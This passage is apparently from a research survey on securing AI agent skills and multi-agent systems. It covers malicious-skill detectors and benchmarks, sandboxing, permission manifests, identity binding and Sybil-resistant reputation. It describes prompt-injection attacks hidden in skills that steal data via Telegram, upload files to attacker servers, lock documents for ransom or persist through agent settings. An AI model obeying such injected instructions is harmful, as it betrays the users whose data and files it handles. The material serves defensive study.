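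The detector keeps the K spans with the highest scores (K was five in the marketplace scan). The judge, a larger model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each of these spans with a little of the surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if any estimate exceeds a threshold. The team chose a strict threshold that had produced no false alarms on a separate set of 151 skills.

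The laboratory test used 141 skills, 21 of which contained an injected instruction. The top five spans included the injected one in 86% of the malicious skills, and the top ten included it in 95%. A simple count of suspicious keywords also reached 86% with five spans but did not improve with ten, because it could not find instructions that contained none of them.

The judge missed far more than the locator did. With ten spans, the locator passed the injected instruction to the judge in 20 of the 21 malicious skills, but the detector flagged only 12. It flagged 11 with five spans, and 10 when the judge examined every span. Strict fixed rules caught four. None of these methods flagged any of the 120 harmless skills. The three versions of the judge differed by only one or two skills, so the test shows that discarding most of the text did little harm to detection, but not that it helped.

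The marketplace scan covered 102,194 skills from LobeHub, 30,228 from ClawHub and 2,512 from skills.sh. Two of the researchers independently read 359 flagged skills in full and discussed their disagreements:

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |
| Total | 359 |

The paper's precision of 83% leaves out both the security tools and the disputed cases:

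131 ÷ (131 + 27) = 131 ÷ 158 = 83%

The security tools help people attack other systems, for example in authorised tests, but don't attack the user who installs them. Counting them as correct flags gives a higher figure:

(131 + 80) ÷ (131 + 80 + 27) = 211 ÷ 238 = 89%

The disputed cases affect precision much more. With the security tools still left out, precision would be 47% if all 121 disputed skills were harmless and 90% if all were malicious. The reviewers had three and five years of experience in computer security and read every skill in full, but they could not settle a third of the cases. People who review skills for an allowlist would face the same uncertainty.

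The 359 skills include some that Locate-and-Judge did not flag, because the reviewers also examined flags from a comparison method in which the same judge read each skill in full. According to the paper's breakdown, Locate-and-Judge correctly flagged 109 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones, which again gives a precision of 83%. Full reading found 81 of the malicious skills but raised only seven false alarms, for a precision of 92%.

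Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills that the reviewers confirmed, or 83%. That is not its recall across the marketplaces, because the reviewers never saw malicious skills that neither method flagged. Its advantage over full reading was greatest for skills whose malicious purpose was hidden behind an ordinary function. It found 68 of these 82 skills, while full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation distracted the judge when it read everything. But full reading caught 22 malicious skills that Locate-and-Judge missed. In 13 of them, the attack was a single line of encoded text that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text.

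Sending fewer spans to the judge cut its input from 1,878 tokens per skill, the average for full reading, to 660. The estimated cost fell from $76 to $34, a useful saving but well short of the "order-of-magnitude" reduction claimed in the paper's abstract. Full reading was already cheap enough for an individual researcher to scan three marketplaces. Neither method runs the skill, and the team did not try to detect malicious code in separate scripts.

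### Spotting a malicious agent from its messages

An agent dealing with somebody else's agent usually has to judge it by its messages rather than its files. Researchers have built detectors for this situation, most of which look at how messages spread through a group of agents.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a group of agents as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as the links between them. After each round of conversation, the system converts the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, which combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags, so the others stop receiving that agent's messages.

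The researchers trained and tested G-Safeguard on groups of agents that answered questions while some members spread misinformation. In one test, agents running GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, passed messages along a chain. The attack's success rate rose from 29% to 46% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard it ended at 27.5%, so the defence stopped the misinformation from spreading but hardly reduced its initial effect. G-Safeguard lowered success rates by about 21 or 22 percentage points in the main prompt-injection tests, by 16 when the attackers had false information in their memory, and by 13 for attacks through tools.

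G-Safeguard learns from examples of malicious agents, and a new attack may look nothing like them. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector using only the messages of normal agents. It creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the numbers that represent normal messages, then teaches the model to group normal agents together and keep the noisy ones apart. An agent's suspicion score then depends on how little it resembles the rest of the group on average. This works best when most of the group is honest and doing similar work. If attackers formed a majority, the honest agents could look like outliers. In an open marketplace, an agent may also differ from the others simply because it has a different job.

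Both systems organise messages into rounds, but agents with different owners act whenever they are ready. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested graph-based detectors under both conditions. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.72 when agents acted in rounds and 0.38 when they did not.

The paper's own system, AcMAS, scored 0.94 and 0.93. It examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, instead of the messages. AcMAS averages the activations from normal runs to get a reference point, then flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. It can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards the reference point so the agent can keep working. Groups protected this way completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% when the defence isolated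 suspected agents.

AcMAS suits a company that runs all the agents itself on open models. Someone dealing with a stranger's agent cannot see its activations and has to rely on its messages. In these experiments, even the graph-based detectors could read the messages of every agent in the group, an advantage they would not have in an open ecosystem.

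## The case for open identity and limits on every agent

Someone dealing with a stranger's agent usually can't inspect it, and an allowlist would exclude most strangers. The third approach lets anyone take part and assumes that some agents and components will turn out to be bad. It requires that somebody answerable stand behind each agent and that no agent have enough access to do great harm. Identifying who is responsible deters people who are afraid of being found, and limiting access also works against those who aren't. Lists and detectors can still help, but their mistakes should no longer be disastrous.

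### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of this position. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer whoever is driving, whereas training works by changing the driver. It gives agent infrastructure three functions.

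One approach is attribution, which means linking an agent's actions to somebody. Identity binding is one way to do this. A service checks who a person or company is, then ties that identity to an agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a court case, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Another function is to shape agents' interactions. A website could open a separate agent channel with its own interface or block of internet addresses. If a malicious prompt started spreading from agent to agent, the site could close the channel without disrupting its human customers. Agents that use the ordinary pages would escape this control, so Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them to the channel with faster service and looser rate limits.

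The remaining function is to detect and remedy harm. A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Two people could agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. Rollbacks can't repair physical damage or make a stolen password secret again. They may also make people careless about supervising their agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an insurance premium or a deductible.

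Some of these mechanisms need wider adoption than others. An agent's ID is useful only if websites and other agents recognise it, but a company can set up rollbacks for its own systems without waiting for anyone else.

### A permission file for visiting agents

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a simple way for websites to set limits. Their model is robots.txt, a convention from 1994 in which a site lists the pages that search engines' crawlers should leave alone. That file covers fetching pages, but agents also click buttons and submit forms. The new file, agent-permissions.json, covers those actions too. It sits at a fixed address on the site, and any page can link to a version of its own. A theatre that sells tickets online might publish this invented example:

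```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01",
    "author": "Riverside Theatre"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#hold-seat", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 4, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
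      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT", "description": "Buy tickets for resale." }
  ]
}
```

An agent may read everything on the site and hold a seat up to four times an hour, but it needs a human's approval before it pays. The selectors, such as "#pay", are labels that already identify buttons in the page's code. The resale rule is in plain English because no single button corresponds to it. The theatre could also add a link to an MCP server if it prefers agents to book that way.

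A cooperative agent can follow the rules about buttons quite strictly. Marro and colleagues wrote a library that lets the software controlling the agent's browser check each click against the file and block forbidden ones before they reach the page, whatever the model outputs. The resale rule, however, goes into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow it. A hostile website could also use that part of the file for prompt injection, so agents should treat it as untrusted text.

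The file can't stop an agent that ignores it. Such an agent could press "#pay" without asking its user, and the theatre would have to rely on its own firewall and rate limits. But the file does give the theatre a basis for blocking only the agents that break its rules, instead of everything that looks automated. Some rules are much easier to check than others. The theatre's server can count held seats if it can recognise a returning agent, for example through signed requests under a scheme such as Web Bot Auth, but it can't directly tell whether a human approved a payment.

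Experience with robots.txt suggests that voluntary rules work when both sides benefit. The big search engines have consistently followed it, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect their file to suit shops, booking services and reference sites. Websites that depend on advertising have less reason to invite visitors that don't look at ads.

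### One request, with and without limits

The theatre can restrict only what happens on its own site. On the user's computer, the equivalent is least privilege, an old rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. A sandbox can enforce this rule in everyday use as well as in tests by limiting which files and network connections the program can use.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and displays them as a heatmap. A user might ask for a heatmap of the last seven days. The skill contains instructions to produce it, but also to collect information about the computer and send it to someone on Telegram. The table shows what happens to that request on an ordinary installation and in a hypothetical sandbox that contains only the folder of work records and has no network connection.

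| What the skill has the agent do | Ordinary installation | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read the work records | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Draw the graph | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history | Succeeds | Finds only what is in the sandbox |
| Send the report and the collected data to Telegram | Succeeds | Fails |

The user gets the same graph with or without the sandbox, but in the sandbox the theft fails even though nobody has noticed anything wrong with the skill.

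This protection has to cover every route out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent whose sandbox restricts tools to one workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. The sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, so tools on an MCP server fall outside it. Another agent, NemoClaw, avoids most of this problem by running entirely inside a sandbox.

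The case is harder if the user asks the agent to send the graph to a colleague on Telegram. The sandbox then has to allow connections to Telegram, and a filter based on web addresses can't distinguish the colleague from the thief. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each action against the user's request. An action exceeds its privileges if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task would succeed just as well without it. Their system, SkillScope, tests the second condition by removing the action and running the task again.

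SkillScope found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. That is about 60 times the share that Liu and colleagues' survey confirmed as malicious, partly because SkillScope also counts skills by honest developers who wrote overly broad instructions. Limits are useful here because nobody has to work out the author's motives. The two experts who checked skills flagged by Locate-and-Judge and a comparison method could not determine the motive for a third of them.

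SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when a task calls for it. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 89%, and every legitimate task still worked. About one excessive action in nine remained, so a rewritten skill should probably still run in a sandbox.

### Who sets the limits

Skill authors can list the tools a skill needs in an optional "allowed-tools" field, but the standard doesn't require agents to enforce it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. A user therefore can't tell from the skill alone whether its stated limits will be enforced.

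Asking the user to approve every action isn't a good substitute. Li and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them unread, as happened with early versions of Android. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead makes whoever controls the product responsible for isolating agents. This is the developer if the agent runs in the developer's own product, and otherwise the company that deploys the agent, together with its cloud provider. Permissions should also fit the current task and expire when it ends.

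Strict limits can make a product less useful. ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, could perform only the operations they had declared, and their code ran on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues regard them as safer by design than MCP servers or skills. But plugins required programming knowledge to write and couldn't describe complicated procedures. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

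### When the harmful instruction looks like part of the job

Some defences train the model to obey trusted instructions and treat everything else as data. They don't suit skills, because a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harmful instruction can look ordinary. The researchers added a line to a PowerPoint skill instructing the agent to back up each edited file to a "central server". This could be a sensible backup or a way to steal files, depending on whether the user's company or an attacker runs the server. Across 202 combinations of injected instruction and task, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models of early 2026.

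Supporters of sandboxes can reply that a sandbox doesn't have to interpret the line, because the upload fails if the server isn't on the list of permitted addresses. But someone has to write that list, and while a company knows where its backups go, a home user may not know which addresses a new skill needs. The third approach therefore still uses allowlists, but to limit what an agent may touch rather than who may publish.

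A sandbox also can't prevent damage to the files it lets an agent change. Another skill from the same test had the agent lock the user's documents with a random password, send the password to the attacker and delete the originals. Blocking the network would only stop the agent from sending the password. If the agent carried on, the documents would still be locked, possibly with a password nobody had. The user would then need a way to restore them, such as a backup the agent can't reach.

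### Reputation when new identities are cheap

Limits reduce the damage from choosing a bad agent, and reputation systems can help people choose a good one by recording how each agent has behaved in past dealings. But an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. A more basic problem is that one person can pose as hundreds of satisfied customers.

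This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant presents many identities. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved how hard it is to prevent without a trusted authority that confirms who is who. One alternative is to make each newcomer do something costly, such as solving a computational puzzle. Another is to let existing members vouch for newcomers. Douceur found that both have serious weaknesses:

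- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If newcomers don't all take the test at the same time, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another with the same machines and create any number of identities.
- If five members have to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets five false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

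ERC-8004, a standard for open registries of agents on blockchains, lets anyone register an agent and lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator rate it. An owner can get around that rule by opening a new wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the standard's first three and a half months on three blockchains, when people registered more than 170,000 agents. Among ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, a single top score was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Submitting that score cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

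The standard doesn't enforce the scale, which makes sabotage just as easy. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One more rating *x* would bring the average down to zero if

1,552 × 99.9 + *x* = 0, so *x* ≈ −155,000

and the registry would accept that number. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

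Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable Sybils because their wallets traced back to a common source of funds. A shared source isn't proof, since one company could fund wallets for many separate customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The standard's designers had warned against averaging all ratings and expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers, but nobody had yet done so.

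Deposits make new identities more expensive. In the version in *The Scalability of Trustless Trust* (2018), a new agent pays in some cryptocurrency and gets it back on leaving. A deposit discourages cheating if the cheat can lose it:

cheating pays if gain > chance of getting caught × deposit

With a $100 deposit and a 20% chance of getting caught, a fraudster expects to lose $20, so any fraud worth more than that is still profitable. The deposit does more against Sybil attacks, because 1,000 identities would tie up $100,000. An attacker can use the same computer to solve a puzzle for each new identity, but can't reuse a deposit until the identity it backs leaves. But rich attackers can afford more identities than honest students can, and somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit.

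Newer designs avoid a single public score. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to contacts the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method. *AgentValve* (2026) limits the money that honest agents expose to a group of unfamiliar agents, and adding false members to the group doesn't raise that limit. Both designs probably favour agents that already have connections, so an honest newcomer without any could be almost as badly off as one waiting to get onto an allowlist.

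Identity binding is a more direct answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a human so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. This brings back the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary. The authority would have less power than an allowlist operator because it would verify people's identities, not the quality of their software, but it could still exclude anyone whose documents it rejected.

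### What a name can and cannot do

ClawHub could remove a prolific malware account such as "hightower6eu", but the person behind it could open another. Identity binding would have let ClawHub ban the person and given victims somebody to sue. It would not have prevented the first thefts, because users can't tell from a publisher's name what a skill will do. Attackers could also still hijack other people's accounts, and those beyond the reach of the courts may not care about being named. Identity is therefore better at stopping repeat offences than first ones, so this approach combines it with limits on every agent.

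Tracing an action to a person doesn't settle who is liable for it. Say a malicious skill hijacks Maria's agent and uses it to buy goods with stolen cards. The shop traces the orders to Maria, who is also a victim. To find the skill's author, investigators need to know who authorised the agent, how it was configured, which tools it used and where the compromise happened. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue for keeping such records across every system an agent uses, and conclude that existing law on agency, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance. Even with complete records, a court might have to divide the blame between the skill's author, the registry, the agent's maker and Maria herself.

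Compulsory identification would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues note that anonymity protects whistleblowers, people at risk of harassment and people with unusual ideas. Identity records can leak, and if services log what each agent does, anyone who stole the logs could pick out valuable targets and plant prompt injections on the websites their agents visit most.

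Chan and colleagues reply that identity binding isn't appropriate for every use of agents, and that it can reveal very little. A credential could show that a real person is responsible for an agent without identifying that person. Services could also admit unidentified agents on stricter terms. The theatre, for example, might let them read its listings but not hold seats. Skills by anonymous authors could be limited in the same way. A legitimate version of "deep-work" would run with access to one folder and no network, but few people should let a skill read their email if they can't trace its author.

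## How accurately detectors find malicious components

Sandboxes and permissions limit what a malicious skill can do, but a registry still has to decide which skills to remove. Software can make that decision only if it finds most malicious skills without flagging too many harmless ones. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common malicious skills are, and published estimates range from about 0.1% to 17% of skills.

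### A benchmark built by running the attacks

To measure recall, researchers need a set of skills they know to be malicious. The best public set used to be the 157 skills from the survey by Liu and colleagues, more than half of which came from a single publisher. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench, which has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Real attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model wrote the other 3,214.

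Registries usually delete malicious skills once somebody reports them, so the 703 were hard to collect. The team took names and accounts from public security reports, searched ClawHub and its mirrors, and recovered deleted skills from the version histories of code repositories. Two researchers then read every skill.

The machine-written skills cover attacks that are rare or missing among the real ones. There are 108 combinations of how an attack is delivered, what it does and where in the skill it hides. The system made each skill as follows:

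1. It picks a combination, such as a prompt injection that steals passwords, and retrieves two examples of similar attacks from collections of malicious Python packages and hostile prompts.
2. It picks a popular harmless skill to use as a disguise.
3. A version of the model Qwen3.5-35B, modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, writes the malicious skill. It also lists the evidence that a successful attack should leave behind.
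4. A coding agent called OpenCode loads the skill in an isolated container and gets an ordinary request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring tools record the network connections it makes, the files it opens and the programs it starts.
5. The skill passes if the recorded evidence matches the list, or if another model, GPT-5.4-mini, is at least 70% confident that the expected behaviour occurred.
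6. If the skill fails, the system sends the reasons back to the first model, which gets up to three more tries.

Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. Nearly 95% of the code injections worked, compared with 76% of the prompt injections. The agent often ignored instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, and only 62.5% of those worked. Two reviewers checked 300 of the skills that passed and agreed that all were malicious.

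The evidence is weaker for prompt injections than for code. A reverse shell leaves a network connection in the logs, but an instruction to slant the agent's answers leaves only text, so verification depends mostly on GPT-5.4-mini's classification. Guo and colleagues also counted a prompt injection as verified if the agent noticed it and refused to comply, so some of the "verified" attacks failed against the agent used to test them.

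### What the detectors caught

The team ran 12 detector configurations on the whole collection. The table shows five of them, with their recall on all the malicious skills, their recall on the 703 real ones, and the harmless skills they flagged.

| Detector | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, real attacks only | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | at least 92% | 937 (23.4%) |
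| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

Every configuration that caught more than half of the malicious skills also flagged at least 15% of the harmless ones. Some configurations did badly on both measures. Skill Security Scan, which uses fixed rules, caught 8.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 21% of the harmless ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't.

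False alarms are common because harmless skills also install programs, run commands and prompt for passwords. Liu and colleagues traced some of Cisco's false alarms to a rule that treated any call to a function named "compile" as possible code injection, including calls to the standard Python function that prepares a text search. Other rules flagged dummy passwords in test files and a routine command for deleting temporary files.

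Sentry, the strongest detector Guo and colleagues tested, had 98.4% recall on all the malicious skills in its full mode, and 97.6% on prompt injection. It also caught more than 91% of the skills for every type of malicious behaviour. These results contradict their abstract, where they write that the strongest detector reaches 98.4% recall on code injection but "collapses" on prompt injection. Recall did drop sharply for other detectors. AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 99.2% on code injection to 74.8% on prompt injection, and it caught only 36% of the skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers. Sentry's main weakness is that it flagged 937 harmless skills, which were among the most popular on ClawHub.

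Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. The team added a scanner for software packages and a prompt-injection detector to Sentry or AI-Infra-Guard. When flagging a skill required a positive result from all three, the false-positive rate fell below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%. When one positive result was enough, the best combination that included Sentry did no better overall than Sentry alone.

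### Why VirusTotal does better on real attacks

VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% on the whole benchmark to 87.9% on the 703 real attacks because most of those attacks are nearly the same. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 609 deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609 but only about 13 of the other 94. It found 3 of the 33 skills that stole passwords or keys directly.

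Guo and colleagues found their real examples through public reports, some of them months old by June, and VirusTotal had already analysed malware from the main campaign in February. A scanner that recognises known malware should therefore do well on this test. Its recall on the first day of a new campaign is probably lower, since no antivirus engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill when VirusTotal first wrote about it.

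Neither figure is a good forecast. The 87.9% would hold only if future attacks looked like those of early 2026, and the 21.6% comes from a collection that deliberately gives rare attacks about as much weight as common ones. A few real skills already look quite different from the main campaign. One, project-init, adds a command to Claude Code's settings so that every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never opens the skill again. Guo and colleagues count 12 skills that target the agent itself in similar ways.

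The paper exaggerates how much VirusTotal's ranking changes. It names Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders, but its breakdown by behaviour shows that Sentry's full mode caught at least 648 of the 703 real attacks, or 92%.

### How often harmless skills set off an alarm

VirusTotal's low false-positive rate also calls for caution, because it partly reflects how the test's 4,000 harmless skills were selected. They were ClawHub's most downloaded skills, and all had passed the marketplace's security screening. VirusTotal is part of that screening, so skills it considered malicious had little chance of getting into the test, where it raised only four false alarms.

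Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published scan results for 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May in *ClawHub Security Signals*. VirusTotal had flagged 1,847 (4.4%) of the 41,743 skills that ClawHub's own system labelled clean, which is 44 times the rate in the benchmark. The 4.4% is only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, because a language model assigned the labels, some of the flagged skills may really be malicious, and the count includes skills that VirusTotal called merely suspicious. By contrast, *MalTool* (2026) reports no false alarms from VirusTotal on a set of ordinary agent tools.

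Results for Cisco's scanner vary even more. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026) ran it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Etteib and colleagues also tried it on 78 of the skills they had reviewed by hand.

| Test of Cisco Skill Scanner | Mode | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 384 of 4,000 (10%) |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 1,465 of 4,000 (37%) |
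| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Rules only | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | Rules only | 10 of 65 (15%) | 0 of 13 |

Much of this spread probably comes from scanner settings. In the November study, the researchers used a separate set of skills to choose their own cutoff for the number of scanner alerts. A low cutoff catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Adding a language model, Qwen3:8B, did not solve the false-alarm problem in that study. The samples also matter. Etteib and colleagues tested only skills that their own methods had already flagged, and 13 harmless skills are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of harmless skills would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

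Tests repeatedly show a trade-off between catching malicious components and avoiding false alarms. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, detectors trained on examples still caught most malicious skills, but only by also flagging harmless skills of unfamiliar kinds. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills.

### How many skills are malicious

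To confirm the 157 malicious skills in their survey, Liu and colleagues first searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or sends data to an outside server. They used fixed rules to look for most of these and GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. They then ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, three to five times with different inputs, and planted fake passwords and keys as bait.

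During these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside server. Two researchers separately examined each skill's logs and code. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they did not count as malicious were legitimate programs such as password managers and security-testing tools.

The team reports 99.6% precision for this process, but the test was easy. Its 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the process had already confirmed, and its 150 harmless ones came from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, so the test left out the harmless skills most likely to cause false alarms. The registries' maintainers removed all 157 confirmed skills, which is better evidence, although they were responding to the team's own reports.

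Recall is the bigger uncertainty. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed as malicious. In 93% of these, they found triggers that had not gone off during the test, such as code that runs only after a certain date or on a company's live servers. Another 2% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. If the same shares hold for all 4,130 and all such skills count as malicious, the total rises from 157 to about 4,100, or 4% of the skills surveyed. In an appendix, the researchers call the skills with unused triggers "dormant malware", but they leave them out of their count. Leaving them out seems right, since a trigger that never went off doesn't prove bad intent, but it makes the reported rate of 0.16% a cautious minimum.

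Other counts are much higher. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of about 17% for OpenClaw skills in early February 2026. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the details behind Snyk's lower count from the same week.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Where | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | OpenClaw skills | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |
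| Koi | Early February | ClawHub | Skills that a researcher confirmed | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | ClawHub and the top 100 on skills.sh | Flagged skills confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | ClawHub | Automatic "malicious" labels | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest and SkillsMP | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
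| Etteib and colleagues | By June | LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | Flagged skills that two reviewers agreed on | 131 of 134,934 (0.1%) |

Much of the spread comes from when each scan was run and which registry it covered. Koi searched ClawHub in the middle of the ClawHavoc campaign, which accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found. Without those, Koi would have found 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%, in line with the lower estimates. ClawHub's open uploads made it an easy target, whereas developers keep many of the skills indexed by SkillsMP and skills.rest for their own use. By June, after ClawHub had introduced scanning, Etteib and colleagues could confirm only 48 malicious skills among 30,228 there, or 0.16%.

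The difference between Koi and Snyk is harder to explain, because both studied ClawHub within a few days of each other. Snyk counted repeated uploads of a skill by the same author only once, but this should not have merged the hundreds of skills in ClawHavoc, which had different names. In the Snyk study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that their scraped dataset undercounts the true total. They also found 534 skills, or 13.4%, with at least one critical problem, such as a suspicious download. Koi may have counted some of those 534 that were not among Snyk's confirmed 76.

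A registry can look far more dangerous when measured by scanner alerts than by confirmed attacks. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh and found that they flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners had all checked, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

Even careful reviewers can disagree about what counts as malicious. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub labelled it suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram, which its description did not make clear. ClawHub labelled another skill malicious because it promoted ways to get past websites' bot checks, though it might not harm the person who installs it.

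### What a warning is worth

With these figures, it is possible to estimate what would happen if a registry of 100,000 skills relied on one detector. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the registry has 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones. Using the rates from MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode gives:

true alarms = 160 × 98.4% ≈ 157

false alarms = 99,840 × 23.4% ≈ 23,400

precision = 157 ÷ (157 + 23,400) ≈ 0.7%

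Sentry's precision was higher in the benchmark, at 80.5%, because half of the skills there are malicious, compared with about one in 600 in this registry. The next table adds VirusTotal and the 12% prevalence that Koi found during ClawHavoc.

| Detector | Prevalence | Malicious skills caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 0.16% | 157 | 3 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
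| VirusTotal | 0.16% | 35 | 125 | 100 | 26% |
| Sentry, full mode | 12% | 11,800 | 200 | 20,600 | 36% |
| VirusTotal | 12% | 2,600 | 9,400 | 90 | 97% |

VirusTotal's precision depends heavily on which estimate of its false-alarm rate is correct. With its 87.9% recall on real attacks, it would catch 141 of the 160 malicious skills at the lower prevalence, and 58% of its warnings would be right. But if it flagged 4.4% of harmless skills, as it did with those that ClawHub labelled clean, it would raise about 4,400 false alarms, and only 3% of its warnings would be right.

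Such details affect Sentry's result less. Even if all the dormant skills in Liu and colleagues' survey are malicious and prevalence is 4%, only 15% of Sentry's warnings would be right. Sentry wrongly flagged 937 of the benchmark's 4,000 harmless skills. For half of its warnings to be right at a prevalence of 0.16%, it could wrongly flag only about 6 of them.

### Blocking and reviewing

Automatic blocking with Sentry would remove nearly a quarter of the registry. At the lower prevalence, it would block about 150 harmless skills for every malicious one. That makes sense only if one malicious skill does more damage than wrongly blocking 150 harmless ones. VirusTotal would block about three harmless skills for every malicious one. A registry could handle 100 mistakes through appeals, but it would still offer 125 malicious skills for download.

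Malicious skills make up a larger share of all skills during a large campaign. If that share reached 12%, Sentry would block fewer than two harmless skills for every malicious one. Blocking skills before reviewing them is then easier to justify, provided that the registry's operators notice the campaign in time.

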